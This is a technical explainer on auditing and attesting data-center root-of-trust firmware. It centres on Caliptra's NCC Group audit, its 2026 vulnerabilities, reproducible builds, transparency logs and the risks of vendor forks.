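S.A.F.E. governs how a review works and leaves open which protections a device should have. In January 2026, the Open Compute Project filled that gap with version 1.0 of S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), a set of minimum requirements for data-center hardware. The text, by Hummel (2026), in *Requirements*, includes these rules:

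- The vendor signs production firmware with a quantum-resistant algorithm, and the device checks the signature before it runs or installs the firmware.
- The device prevents rollback.
- A root of trust measures everything that affects security, including debugging modes, and reports the results on request.
- Operators can update all firmware without physical access to the device, except for the first, unchangeable stage.
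- Shared devices such as GPUs can keep tenants' data apart, and can erase it all between users.
- Roots of trust have protection against fault injection and against attacks that read secrets from power use or timing.

S.O.L.I.D. also changes the rules on publication by requiring a compliant vendor to have both the design and the source code reviewed under S.A.F.E. and to publish the short-form report. A missing report is therefore a warning sign when a vendor claims compliance. A compliant product can still have known vulnerabilities, which Hummel leaves each customer to judge case by case, based on how it plans to use the device and what other defences it has.

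Accelerators must meet S.O.L.I.D.'s general rules and its rules for system memory and roots of trust, according to *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article promoting a review service from the test-equipment company Keysight. Only standalone accelerators must also meet the rules for whole platforms. Those rules contain S.O.L.I.D.'s stated preference for Caliptra, so the preference does not cover a typical accelerator card inside a server.

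Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* explains that vendors declare their own compliance and reviewers check the declarations during S.A.F.E. reviews. When a device misses a requirement, the reviewer can record why it is secure anyway. That flexibility is reasonable for such varied hardware, but it means a buyer has to read the explanations as well as the claim of compliance.

S.O.L.I.D. does not require vendors to publish their source code. The Open Compute Project had earlier considered rewarding openness in a plan for security badges, which it expected to introduce in 2021. The plan, described in *OCP Security Announces Version 1.0 Specs for Root of Trust*, required a vendor seeking the silver badge to be willing to open parts of its solution to the community.

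### NCC Group's audit of Caliptra 0.9

Caliptra's source code is public, and Microsoft also hired the security firm NCC Group to review version 0.9 under S.A.F.E. in 2023. NCC Group published the full report as well as the short form, so outsiders can see how such a review is done, including its failures and shortcuts.

Two consultants, supported by two colleagues, spent 30 person-days on the review between 16 August and 14 September. They read the source code of the boot ROM, the first mutable code and the runtime firmware. Microsoft asked them, among other things, to look for ways around the firmware checks, measurements that could go missing, and keys left in memory.

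NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) reports a total of 26 vulnerabilities. The full report, *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), classes half of them as informational, meaning they were not exploitable at the time.

| Severity | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | |
| High | 2 | A way to run unsigned firmware; a command that changed the keys of unrelated components |
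| Medium | 5 | A timing difference that exposed secret identifiers; commands that could corrupt or exhaust a data structure |
| Low | 6 | A buffer overflow in the measurement log; memory that was not always wiped |
| Informational | 13 | Outdated libraries in build tools; comments that contradicted the code |

The most serious flaw was in the ROM. To check a firmware image, the ROM used a hashing circuit that it shared with the rest of the chip, and a lock was supposed to stop both from using it at once. The ROM checked the lock in two steps, and malicious code elsewhere on the chip could exploit the gap between them:

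1. The malicious code takes the lock, and the ROM sees that somebody holds it.
2. The malicious code releases the lock just before the ROM checks whether the rest of the chip is the holder. The ROM concludes that it must hold the lock itself.
3. The malicious code takes the lock again and makes the circuit hash a clean copy of the firmware, which the attacker has placed further along in the image.
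4. The ROM compares that hash with the signed table of contents, finds a match, and runs the attacker's code, which occupies the place where the clean code should be.

Every signature in this attack is valid, and the ROM appears to perform each check correctly. The Caliptra team fixed the flaw by moving image checks to a separate hashing circuit that the rest of the chip cannot reach. Version 1.0 of the specification followed five months later. If the audit had found the flaw later, chips could have carried it in a ROM that nobody could change.

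The other high-risk flaw was in the service that lets the rest of the chip record measurements and obtain signatures. The service arranges components in a tree and derives keys from each component's position. Adding a component in one branch could change a setting further up the tree, which would change the keys of other branches. The chip could then sign an attestation with one key and send a certificate for another, so a verifier would reject a genuine attestation. This service had 11 of the 26 findings, more than any other part of the firmware.

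NCC Group considers memory errors the main source of vulnerabilities in embedded systems. The Caliptra team wrote its firmware in Rust, a language that prevents most such errors, and the auditors found only one low-impact case. However, the code contained hundreds of "unsafe" blocks, where Rust's usual protections do not fully apply. The auditors did not have time to check them all, so they concentrated on those an attacker could reach from outside.

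Kisliakov and colleagues consider the real root of the measurements in passive mode to be the component that loads Caliptra's firmware, because Caliptra cannot measure that component's code.

The auditors did the retest in the week of 9 October and found another flaw, this one in the defences against fault injection. The source appeared to make the ROM wait for a random time before reading and comparing important values, so that an attacker could not tell when to inject a fault. In the compiled instructions, the auditors saw that the chip read the values before the delay began. Someone reading only the source could easily have missed this, which is a good reason to examine the binary even when the source is public.

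By 13 October, the auditors had judged all the findings fixed, though their table marks one informational item as "risk accepted", meaning the team chose to leave it unfixed. The audit was also limited because the latest draft of one industry specification was available only to members of the body that writes it, so the auditors had to compare part of the code with an older version. The circuit design was officially out of scope, although the auditors consulted it when needed.

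### CVE-2026-6458 and the limits of one audit

On 23 June 2026, OSV, a database of software flaws, published an entry for a flaw in Caliptra's runtime firmware. The flaw affects versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.1 and 2.1.0 and has a medium severity score of 5.1 (OSV, *CVE-2026-6458*, 2026).

The flaw is in the code for AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts data and produces a short tag. The recipient recalculates the tag, and a mismatch shows that the data was altered. AES-GCM can also authenticate extra data without encrypting it. Caliptra can process a long message in pieces, carrying a running total from each piece to the next. When a caller supplied no extra data, the firmware did not save the running total after the first piece. The final tag therefore did not cover that piece, and an attacker could change it without being detected.

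NCC Group reviewed version 0.9 in 2023, and this flaw affects versions from 2.0.0 onward, so the auditors could not have caught it. The project has added a lot of code since that review. A buyer who is told that Caliptra has been audited should therefore ask which version, and compare the firmware hash in the short-form report with the measurement from the chip. That comparison depends on reproducible builds, which let outsiders confirm that the reviewed source produces the same binary.

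The flaw also got past other safeguards that were in place by then. Microsoft's account of version 2.1 describes published tests and formal verification by outside firms. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) mentions ongoing work to assess Caliptra but does not specify which versions or parts its staff examined. A test that compared Caliptra's tags with those of an independent AES-GCM program should have caught the error, if it used a message in several pieces with no extra data. A test in which Caliptra checked its own tags might have missed it, because the same mistake could occur both when creating a tag and when checking it.

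### Whether open source helps attackers

One argument for secrecy is that an attacker needs to find only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all, so making the code easier to read may help the attacker more. Another is that a fix in a public repository shows attackers where to look before operators have installed it. Defenders also cannot count on volunteers to find flaws first. OSV's list of affected builds for CVE-2026-6458 goes back to 20 November 2025, so the faulty code was public for at least seven months before the advisory appeared.

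The risk from public fixes is the easiest to reduce. OpenPRoT, another open root-of-trust project, develops security fixes in a private copy of its code and shows the details only to invited collaborators until it publishes an advisory. Attackers can still study a fix once it is public, but vendors with staff among the collaborators get time to prepare their updates first.

Closing the source also keeps out more defenders than determined attackers. A well-funded attacker can bribe an employee or steal the code, which an auditor, a customer or an academic will not normally do. The H100 study showed that closed source hinders outside researchers without hiding every flaw. A root of trust should also remain secure when everyone knows how it works, because its secrets are in its keys. The Caliptra audit supports opening the source, since two outsiders with access to it found a way to run unsigned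 firmware in about a month, while the team could still change the ROM.

It supports only part of the case, though, because a confidential reviewer with the same files could have found the same flaw. Public source also lets people check the reviewer's work, bring in a second reviewer without asking permission, and see what the first one left out. Those are the main benefits for a tenant or regulator that has no contract with the vendor.

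AI systems that search for flaws could change this balance, but there is little public evidence from 2026 on how well they do this in root-of-trust firmware. OSV's record for CVE-2026-6458 does not credit anyone with finding the flaw, so it does not show whether AI played a part. For now, any answer about which side gains rests on reasoning.

Cheap automated review would help most with work like checking hundreds of unsafe blocks, which NCC Group's auditors ran out of time to do. A project could repeat the review for every release, and so could outsiders if the source is public. Attackers could use the same tools, and the better those tools become at analyzing binaries, the less protection a vendor gets from keeping its source closed.

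Defenders have a head start because they can search the code before any chip runs it. They lose it once the firmware is in use, because a fix then has to reach every machine before an attacker finds the same flaw. AI-assisted search should therefore favour defenders who review each release in advance and install updates quickly, but favour attackers when chips go unpatched for months or when nobody searched the boot ROM thoroughly before production.

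## Checking that the reviewed code is the code on the chip

A reviewer reads source code, but a chip runs a binary that someone else built, signed and delivered. A vendor could publish clean source and ship firmware built from a different copy, and the review would still be accurate about the source. It therefore proves nothing about a particular device until four links hold:

1. The reviewed source produces a particular binary.
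2. The vendor's signed release contains that binary.
3. The reference value that verifiers use belongs to that release.
4. The chip's attestation report matches the reference value.

### From source to binary

Vendors often describe a release with a software bill of materials, a list of its components. Lebon (2026), in *Reproducible builds in Project Hummingbird*, points out that a builder can publish an innocent-looking list and still put malware in the image. A reproducible build, in which anyone can turn the same source into an identical binary, is much better evidence because an outsider can rebuild the firmware and compare the two files bit for bit.

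Ordinary builds often fail this comparison for harmless reasons. The firmware company 3mdeb (2019) lists the usual ones: the build inserts the compilation time, the user or machine name, or random data, or it uses source that can change between builds, such as the newest commit on a branch. Developers have to remove all of these before a mismatch is evidence that the chip's code differs from the reviewed code.

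Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible Coreboot* covers tests of whether separate builds of coreboot, open-source boot firmware for PCs and servers, produce identical images. The testers build each image twice, vary some conditions between the builds, and compare the results. They leave out payloads, the programs that coreboot starts once the hardware is ready, and they use the same compiler both times. A compiler that secretly inserted malicious code would insert it in both builds, so the images would still match. An outsider who rebuilds firmware should therefore get the compiler from somewhere other than the vendor.

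Reproducible builds also help with repeat reviews. The Yocto Project's *Reproducible Builds* explains that when a developer rebuilds a product to add a security fix, the binaries should change only in the components that the fix touched. A reviewer with a vendor's description of its changes could compare the old and new binaries to check that nothing else changed.

An outsider can start with the table of contents in each Caliptra firmware image. According to CHIPS Alliance, it records the Git commit of the build, which identifies the exact state of the source, and a SHA-384 hash of each program. The builder supplies the commit, so somebody has to rebuild from it and get the same hashes to confirm it. They also need the compiler version and build settings, which a buyer should ask the integrator for, because having the source code does not guarantee that the rebuild will match.

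CHIPS Alliance intends integrators to adopt its reference code unmodified, so outsiders can at least try to rebuild the Caliptra core's firmware from source. They cannot rebuild the integrator's MCU firmware unless the integrator publishes the source. For closed firmware, a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement could rebuild the binary and put its hash in the short-form report. If the reviewer instead copies a hash from the vendor, readers must trust the vendor's claim that the binary was built from the reviewed source.

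### From binary to signed release

A rebuilt image will not completely match the vendor's signed file, because only the vendor can produce its signature. Dasharo, a project that distributes open firmware, deals with this in a worked example for a laptop by using a tool called romscope to split the published and home-built images into parts and compare them. Two parts differ, and the tool reports that the files match apart from their signatures, probably because the builders used different keys. Any other difference would need an explanation.

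The comparison is simpler for Caliptra because the signatures and public keys are stored apart from the programs. An outsider can hash the rebuilt programs, look for those hashes in the table of contents, and check the vendor's signature on the header that covers the table.

Encryption can prevent outsiders from comparing the reviewed code with the code on the chip. In subsystem mode, Caliptra offers integrators a service for decrypting the chip's other firmware. An accelerator with a fully open root of trust could therefore load firmware that outsiders see only in encrypted form.

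A valid signature also doesn't rule out a secret second release. The vendor can sign two binaries with the same version number, publish one and send the other to a single customer. Someone who steals the signing key can do the same, and the chip will accept both. The Open Compute Project's secure boot design requires signing keys to be revocable, but the vendor can only revoke a key after somebody notices the misuse.

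### From signed release to reference value

A verifier needs to know which measurements to expect, and vendors usually publish them in a signed file called a reference manifest. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the manifest for its ConnectX-7 network chip. The manifest contains a version number for the measurement format and SHA-512 hashes of four stages of boot firmware. NVIDIA lists only measurements that affect the device's security, which avoids false alarms over harmless differences but also lets NVIDIA decide what a verifier checks.

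Gu and colleagues found that the verifier for the H100 reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the GPU's attestation report and downloads NVIDIA's manifests for those versions. It checks each manifest's signature through a certificate chain ending in a root certificate it already holds. The GPU's report determines which manifests apply, so an old VBIOS with a known flaw will match its old manifest unless NVIDIA has withdrawn that manifest. A match shows that the firmware is genuine and intact, but the verifier needs a separate rule about which versions are recent enough.

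The vendor that signs the firmware also supplies the manifest, so it could prepare a special release for one customer and give that customer's verifier a matching manifest. Checking signatures would not reveal this, because both files would be validly signed.

### How a transparency log exposes a secret release

A transparency log is a public, append-only list of released firmware that makes secret releases detectable. In Google's demonstration, documented on pkg.go.dev, the vendor submits a manifest for the new firmware to the log, waits until the log includes it, and only then builds the update package. A separate monitor program watches the log for suspicious entries. The vendor could skip the log to release firmware secretly, so the installer or the verifier has to reject any firmware that comes without proof that it is in the log.

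That proof would be slow if everyone had to download the whole log. Logs avoid this with a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. Suppose a log holds four firmware packages: a bootloader (P1), a kernel (P2), an attestation service (P3) and an update tool (P4). H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end.

```
                 root = H(H12 ‖ H34)
                /                   \
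      H12 = H(H1 ‖ H2)        H34 = H(H3 ‖ H4)
        /         \             /         \
  H1 = H(P1)  H2 = H(P2)  H3 = H(P3)  H4 = H(P4)
```

A verifier that has the attestation service, P3, and a root it trusts needs only two more digests, H4 and H12. It makes three calculations:

1. It hashes P3 to get H3.
2. It hashes H3 together with H4 to get H34.
3. It hashes H12 together with H34 and compares the result with the root.

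The two digests H4 and H12 are the inclusion proof for P3. Changing any bit of P3 changes H3 and every digest above it. The verifier doesn't need the other three packages. The proof grows by one digest each time the number of packages doubles, so a log with 1,024 entries needs ten digests, or 480 bytes with SHA-384.

The log's operator signs the root, so a dishonest operator could show one version of the log to the public and another to a victim. Verifiers and monitors can catch this by comparing the roots they received. They can also ask for a consistency proof, another short list of digests, which shows that the current log still contains every earlier entry in its original place.

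A log is useful only if somebody reads it. Outside reviewers who see only a digest can tell that a release exists but not what the code does, so they also need the binary, and preferably the source.

### From reference value to the chip's report

Caliptra's boot certificates contain digests of the first mutable code and the runtime firmware, so a verifier that has rebuilt both programs can check them against its own digests without a manifest from the vendor. It still needs a manifest for the integrator's firmware.

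The certificates also contain a flag for an open debugging port. The verifier should reject a chip with this flag even if every digest matches, because someone using the port could change the code after the chip has measured it.

Measurements of the chip's other components are harder to interpret because these components can restart or receive updates independently. Caliptra keeps a reboot counter for each. In CHIPS Alliance's example, a component starts with firmware A and resets once. It then receives firmware B, which brings the counter to 2, and resets twice more. The event log has only two entries, "0, A" and "2, B", and the counter stands at 4. The verifier infers from the log and counter that the component loaded A, A, B, B and B, and hashes them in that order to reproduce the measurement. A verifier that ignored the resets would get the wrong value and might reject a sound chip.

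A server can contain devices from many suppliers, each with its own practices. The Open Compute Project (2020) published common requirements for attesting these devices, and a 2023 revision defined how they should use SPDM for attestation.

Two gaps remain even when every measurement matches:

- **The boot ROM.** Caliptra's certificates do not include a digest of it. The verifier relies on the vendor's certificate to show that the chip is a genuine product with the expected ROM. A runtime version does not identify the ROM either, because CHIPS Alliance numbers them separately and runtime 1.2 can run on ROM 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2.
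- **The connection.** A dishonest host could forward the verifier's challenge to a clean chip and pass back its answer. The random number in the challenge does not prevent this, because the answer is fresh. The verifier has to tie the report to the encrypted connection it will use, for example by sending data only under a key that the attested chip holds.

### A proposal to measure each package separately

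Most of these checks treat a firmware image as one object. This is workable for Caliptra's firmware, which has only two programs, but awkward for a large image with many parts from different sources. A proposal on the CHIPS Alliance programme for the October 2026 Open Compute Project summit is to log, measure and update each package separately.

Dhananjay Phadke of Microsoft and Felipe Zimmerle da Nobrega Costa of KonaSense are due to present it on 15 October. They propose it for the firmware of baseboard management controllers (BMCs), the small computers that monitor and control servers. Today, vendors ship BMC firmware as a single signed image, so they must re-sign the whole image to update one package. An attestation report can identify the image but not the packages in it.

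Under the proposal, the builder gives each package its own entry in a public transparency log, identified by the package's digest. When the BMC starts, it measures each package and combines the measurements in a Merkle tree. The boot signature covers the root of that tree, and the BMC also records the root in its TPM, a security chip with measurement registers like Caliptra's. A verifier can then check one package with an inclusion proof, as in the example above. If someone finds a flaw in the update tool, an operator could find every BMC that contains the affected package, regardless of the full image's version number.

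The presenters also expect the proofs to help prevent rollback. An old package will not match the current root, though the verifier must still have a way to identify the current root. Their demonstration uses the Yocto build system, whose reproducible output would let outsiders rebuild a single package.

The proposal is at an early stage, and its published description does not mention applying it to accelerator firmware. A BMC still matters to an accelerator's security because, in Caliptra's subsystem mode, it typically delivers the accelerator's firmware at boot. An accelerator vendor could use the same method for its own larger images. Reviewers would still need to check packages together, because two packages that are sound separately can interact badly.

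### What Apple publishes for Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses a public log on a large scale in Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too demanding for a user's phone or laptop. The service runs on servers with Apple's own chips. When Apple announced it in June 2024, the company promised to record the measurements of all the code on these servers in a public, append-only log. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match an entry in that log, and this encryption also ties the attestation to the connection.

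Apple also promised to publish the software image of every production build within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if it had already released a relevant update. The images include unencrypted copies of the iBoot bootloader and of sepOS, the firmware that runs on the Secure Enclave, the processor that guards the chip's keys. Apple had not published this firmware unencrypted for any of its platforms before.

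**Most of the source code remains closed.** In October 2024, Apple released the source of some components, including the one that creates and checks the servers' attestations, along with tools for running the server software on a Mac. Researchers have to analyse the rest as binaries, and they cannot rebuild an image to compare it with the published one. The images do not include the boot ROM, which is in the silicon, and Apple has not published the chip's circuit design.

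| Link | Caliptra in a vendor's chip | NVIDIA H100 | Apple's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source to binary | Outsiders can attempt it for the core, rarely for the vendor's own code | Closed to outsiders | Closed except for some components |
| Binary to signed release | Program hashes are in the signed image | Outsiders can get the GSP's binary but not FSP's | Apple publishes the images |
| Release to reference value | Up to the vendor | Signed manifests from NVIDIA | Public log |
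| Reference value to attestation | Digests are in the boot certificates | Up to 64 measurements in a signed report | The user's device checks before it sends data |

Apple's scheme would therefore be good at exposing a secret release, while Caliptra makes it easier to find out what the code does. A vendor could combine them by publishing its boot and attestation source and logging every release. Apple's 90-day limit is a weakness, since users may depend on a build for weeks before outsiders can examine it. But Apple could not quietly remove the log entry afterwards, which should discourage it from shipping anything it would not want researchers to find.

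### What a matching report cannot show

A matching report shows that approved code loaded, not that the code is free of flaws. A chip with a runtime affected by CVE-2026-6458, the encryption flaw in Caliptra, would pass every check in this section, because the vendor built, signed and published that firmware in good faith.

The chip also measures code before running it, so if an attacker later exploits a memory error to change the running program, the measurement stays the same and the chip keeps signing reports that look correct. A loading error can have a similar effect. NCC Group (2023) found that Caliptra's early ROM could verify a clean image and load a malicious one. If a chip records the digest of the copy it checked and then runs another copy, its report describes the wrong code. In CVE-2026-11835, covered in a later section, attestation likewise kept reporting the verified digest.

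A cold boot removes changes that exist only in memory, so an operator can restart and re-attest a chip before giving it a sensitive job. Restarting does not fix the vulnerability an attacker used to make those changes. The Open Compute Project warns cloud providers against relying on attestation alone and calls for devices that block unauthorised code themselves.

### Unknown, outdated and withdrawn versions

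The verifier's owner has to decide in advance what happens when a report does not match an approved, current version. A tenant, an operator and a regulator may choose different deadlines, but the basic responses should be similar.

| Version | How the verifier recognises it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | No reference value matches the measurement | Send no secrets or work; investigate |
| Outdated | The measurement matches an older approved version | Allow until a fixed deadline, which is shorter if the newer version repairs a security flaw |
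| Withdrawn | The measurement is on a list of rejected versions | Refuse at once, even though the signature is valid |

An unknown firmware version often has an innocent cause, such as a new release whose manifest has not reached the verifier. The verifier should fetch the latest manifests and try again, but it should not trust the chip in the meantime. If the firmware has a valid vendor signature but no entry in the log, the vendor may have released it secretly, or someone may have signed it with a stolen key. The owner should report it to the vendor and to whoever monitors the log.

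**Outdated versions** need a replacement deadline because operators cannot update every machine on the day of a release. The owner should set a minimum version for each kind of firmware, since an old release will still match its own manifest. Caliptra's certificates list both the firmware's security version number and the minimum in the chip's fuses. If the minimum is lower than the firmware's number, the chip has current firmware but may accept an older version after its next restart.

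**Withdrawn versions** need a separate list, because an append-only log keeps the entry for a bad release forever. The list should be dated, or an attacker who controls the network could keep supplying an old copy made before the bad version was added. The same attacker could block the H100 verifier's requests to NVIDIA's certificate-status service, so a verifier that gets no answer should rely on the last answer it received only for a short, fixed time and then refuse to approve the chip.

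After a withdrawal, the owner also needs to know which chips ran the bad version before their last update. Caliptra's cumulative register holds that history, but a cold boot clears it. So the operator should collect a report from each chip before restarting it, then install the repaired version and attest again. Tenants should replace any passwords, model keys or other secrets they gave a chip while it was running the bad version, because these may have leaked.

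## Keeping vendors' versions close to the common source

A list of withdrawn versions works only if a version number refers to the same code on every chip. That stops being true of shared firmware once each chip company keeps its own copy.

A fork is a copy of shared code that a company changes and maintains separately. Few companies set out to create one. It usually happens in stages over several years:

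1. The company copies the release that is current when it starts designing its chip.
2. Its engineers adapt the copy to the chip's memory sizes, addresses and extra circuits, and add commands that their own software needs.
3. The company freezes the code for certification. A certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, covers the exact version the laboratory tested, so later changes cost time and money.
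4. The shared project moves on. When it publishes a fix that seems important, an engineer copies that fix into the frozen code by hand, which programmers call cherry-picking, and leaves the rest.

After a few rounds of this, the number of the original release says little about which flaws the firmware has.

### How divergence weakens security

Upstream fixes can stop applying once a company changes its copy of the code. A software fix lists the lines to remove and add, together with the lines around them. If the company has rewritten those lines, the fix fails to apply, and an engineer has to work out the equivalent change. That failure is at least visible. It is worse when the fix applies cleanly but the company had earlier copied the faulty function into its own driver, where the flaw remains. Upstream developers also sometimes repair a bug without realising that it affects security, so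 nobody downstream knows to pick up the repair.

**New flaws appear in the changed parts.** Fewer people read a company's private changes, and the shared tests may not cover them. A change can also undo an earlier repair. The Caliptra team closed its most serious early flaw by giving the ROM its own hashing circuit, which the rest of the chip cannot reach. An integrator that merged the two hashing circuits to save space could bring the flaw back without changing any firmware.

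A S.A.F.E. short-form report covers only firmware with the hash it lists, so if a vendor changes even one byte of the reviewed code, the report doesn't cover the vendor's version. Most of the reviewer's conclusions may still hold for that version, but an outsider who can't see the changes can't tell which ones.

### What holds integrators to Caliptra's code

The founders started Caliptra partly to avoid this problem. According to SemiAnalysis, Microsoft and Google seem to have wanted different roots of trust in their own and their suppliers' chips, and AMD tried to get them to agree on one design. Otherwise, a supplier to both would have had to maintain two. CHIPS Alliance lists avoiding fragmentation among the project's goals and intends integrators to use the reference circuit and firmware code unmodified.

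Caliptra's Apache 2.0 licence does not enforce that intention, because it lets anyone change the code and sell the result. The chip does not enforce it either, because the integrator puts the digest of its own signing keys in the fuses, and the ROM accepts any firmware signed with those keys.

The project influences vendors mainly through its trademark. According to slides by CHIPS Alliance (2025), the committee of founding companies controls trademark licensing. Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* states that a manufacturer must complete a trademark audit before claiming that a product uses Caliptra, and that many combine the audit with a S.A.F.E. review. Keysight and Tetrel both sell this work, so they have an interest in presenting it as necessary. But Antmicro's *Caliptra Documentation*, an index of the project's documents, also lists a trademark policy and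 a written audit process.

OpenTitan, another open-source root-of-trust project, protects its name in a similar way. It lets others use the name without written permission for unmodified designs and for certified, approved chips.

A trademark is a reasonable tool for this because it leaves people free to experiment with the code while giving buyers a name they can rely on. It doesn't restrain a company that changes the code and sells the result as its own root of trust. An audit also covers the product only as it was on one date, and the company can sign different firmware the next month. A buyer can detect that change by comparing the chip's measurements with digests of the public build, as the previous section explained.

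### What integrators still have to supply

An integrator that follows the rule exactly still has a lot of work to do. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* sets out what the surrounding chip must provide and what counts as proof that it does. The table lists some of the requirements that matter most for security.

| Item | The integrator's task | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Key that unscrambles the factory secret | Generate it properly, wire it in before manufacture, hide it from debugging tools | Mostly a statement of conformance |
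| Fuses | Burn them at the factory and close the debugging paths that can read them | Test on the finished chip |
| Random numbers | Supply a physical noise source, or random numbers from elsewhere on the chip | Statement of conformance |
| Clock | Derive it from an oscillator on the chip; defend against outside interference | Statement of conformance |
| Bus identities | Give each block on the chip a number that no other block uses | Statement of conformance |
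| Measurements | Send Caliptra a measurement of all other replaceable code and security settings | Statement listing what the integrator counts as such |

The integrator declares its own conformance. Only five of the requirements call for a test on the finished silicon, and all five concern fuses. The last row of the table leaves the most to the integrator's judgment about what counts as replaceable code. If the integrator leaves a microcontroller off the list, every attestation from that chip will omit the microcontroller's firmware and still look complete.

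The rule against modification also has approved exceptions. An integrator may replace the circuits that switch clocks on and off with versions suited to its manufacturing process, and may remove an instruction cache that Caliptra never uses. These changes seem harmless, but they mean "unmodified" describes the design's logic, not every gate on the chip.

In subsystem mode, the integrator also supplies the MCU firmware. The project publishes MCU firmware and a software development kit as a starting point, and integrators can extend and customise the kit, according to the 2025 slides. Forks of Caliptra are therefore most likely to appear in the MCU code, because the project invites changes there and the integrator may have good reasons to keep its additions private.

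### CVE-2026-7328: the same code on different chips

Two integrators can use identical firmware and still have different security problems. For example, a flaw published on 22 July 2026 affects version 2.1.0 of the runtime firmware in subsystem mode. OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) rates its severity as medium (6.8).

Three of the runtime's commands accept an address on AXI, the bus that connects blocks inside the chip. Callers use the address to point Caliptra to data instead of passing all of it through Caliptra's mailbox, a small shared memory for commands. The firmware did not check whether the caller was entitled to use that address. An attacker with privileged access to the machine could supply a bad address and make Caliptra stop working. OSV describes the security impact beyond that loss of service as "integration-specific".

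The reason may lie in how the chip controls access on its bus. Each request carries a number that identifies the block that sent it, and the chip uses these numbers to decide which blocks may read or write what. CHIPS Alliance requires the numbers to be unique so that no block can pose as another. But when a caller gives Caliptra an address to fetch data from, the request carries Caliptra's number, so the caller gets the use of Caliptra's access without breaking the rule on unique numbers.

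Suppose two companies build chips with this firmware. On the first, the bus lets Caliptra reach only a small command buffer, so a bad address produces an error or a hang. On the second, the designers let Caliptra reach most of the chip's memory because that made firmware loading simpler, so an attacker might be able to make Caliptra access another processor's memory. Both chips would report the same digest for the runtime, and a reviewer who had read only the shared code could not tell how serious the flaw was on either.

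No public source describes a chip on which the flaw does more than deny service, so the second chip is only a possibility. It still gives a buyer reason to ask for the chip's address map and the list of what Caliptra is allowed to reach on the bus, neither of which is in the shared source code.

### Why the upstream project fixes flaws twice

Caliptra has its own release lines, and CHIPS Alliance keeps a separate development branch for the firmware of each recent one. A flaw older than the split between the 2.0 and 2.1 firmware must therefore be fixed separately in each. Three advisories from the summer of 2026 show how the lines compare.

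| Flaw | Part | 2.0 line | 2.1 line | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-6458 (encryption tag) | Runtime | 2.0.0 to 2.0.1 | 2.1.0 | 5.1, medium |
| CVE-2026-7328 (bus addresses) | Runtime | Not affected | 2.1.0 | 6.8, medium |
| CVE-2026-11836 (debug unlock) | Boot ROM | 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 | 2.1.0 to 2.1.1 | 1.8, low |
| | Mutable firmware | 2.0.0 to 2.0.1 | 2.1.0 | |

The section on reviews covers this encryption flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-51610 · Caliptra · Core Runtime Firmware* (2026) gives the same version ranges for it as OSV.

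CVE-2026-11836 concerns the debugging port, which an engineer can open on a chip in service only with a token from the integrator's signing service. Each token is meant to work on one device, but CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-11836* explains that Caliptra did not check which device the token was for. Someone with access to the signing service could therefore use a token to open a different chip that accepted the same signing key. A random number in each request still prevents anyone from reusing an old token. The limited effect explains the low score in OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026), published on 4 August. Even so, the project has to correct four components, the ROM and the mutable firmware in each of the two lines.

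The project could avoid the double work if everyone moved to 2.1, but chips built on 2.0 cannot. In the 1.x series, runtime 1.2 also runs on 1.0 and 1.1 hardware, so one firmware release could serve every 1.x chip. For the 2.x series, CHIPS Alliance lists 2.1 firmware as compatible only with 2.1 circuits and a 2.1 ROM, and 2.0 firmware only with 2.0 circuits and a 2.0 ROM. One hardware change in 2.1, according to ABI Research's *Caliptra 2.1 RTL Released by CHIPS Alliance*, is a new version of the accelerator for quantum-resistant cryptography. A company that builds a chip on 2.0 will therefore depend on fixes to the 2.0 branch for as long as the chip is in use.

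Developers are less likely to miss a fix if they have a written routine for copying fixes between branches. Before version 2.0 was finished, Caliptra's developers wrote an early branching plan that called for copying every fix from the 1.x code into the new 2.x branch once a week. This works well while the newer branch is still in development. Once both branches are in products, developers also have to copy fixes from the newer code to the older, which is harder because the older code may lack functions that a fix relies on.

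### What happened with server firmware

Caliptra is too new to show what years of divergence do, but server firmware has a longer record. AMI sells MegaRAC, which runs on a server's BMC, and UEFI firmware, which starts the main processor. Server makers license the code, adapt it to their boards and ship it under their own names.

**CVE-2024-54085** was a flaw in MegaRAC's login check, with the maximum severity score of 10. The firmware accepted requests without a password if they seemed to come from the server's own operating system, and an attacker could fake that with a line in the request. The attacker could then control the server, install malicious firmware or damage the machine permanently. The security company Eclypsium found the flaw while studying AMI's repair of a similar one from 2023.

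AMI released its fix to server makers on 11 March 2025, and Eclypsium published its findings a week later. Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw on models from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack, and found more than a thousand potentially exposed servers on the internet. It expected other makers' products to have the flaw, but nobody has published a full count of affected products. HPE and Lenovo released updates by the time Eclypsium published its findings or soon after. Asus followed in April with updates for four workstation boards. On 25 June, 106 days after AMI's fix, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

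This case is good evidence that a flaw in shared firmware spreads to many makers and that each adds its own delay. It is weaker evidence against forks themselves, because the flaw came from AMI's common code rather than the makers' changes. There is also no public information on how much of the delay came from adapting the fix rather than testing and scheduling it.

An older flaw in the same firmware family shows more directly how a fix can fail to reach server makers. MegaRAC includes lighttpd, an open-source web server whose developers fixed a memory error in August 2018 without issuing a security advisory. In April 2024, the security company Binarly reported that the error was still present in BMC firmware on Intel and Lenovo servers, some of it released as recently as 2023. The fix had been public for more than five years but had not passed from lighttpd through AMI to the two companies.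 By the time of the report, they no longer supported the affected models.

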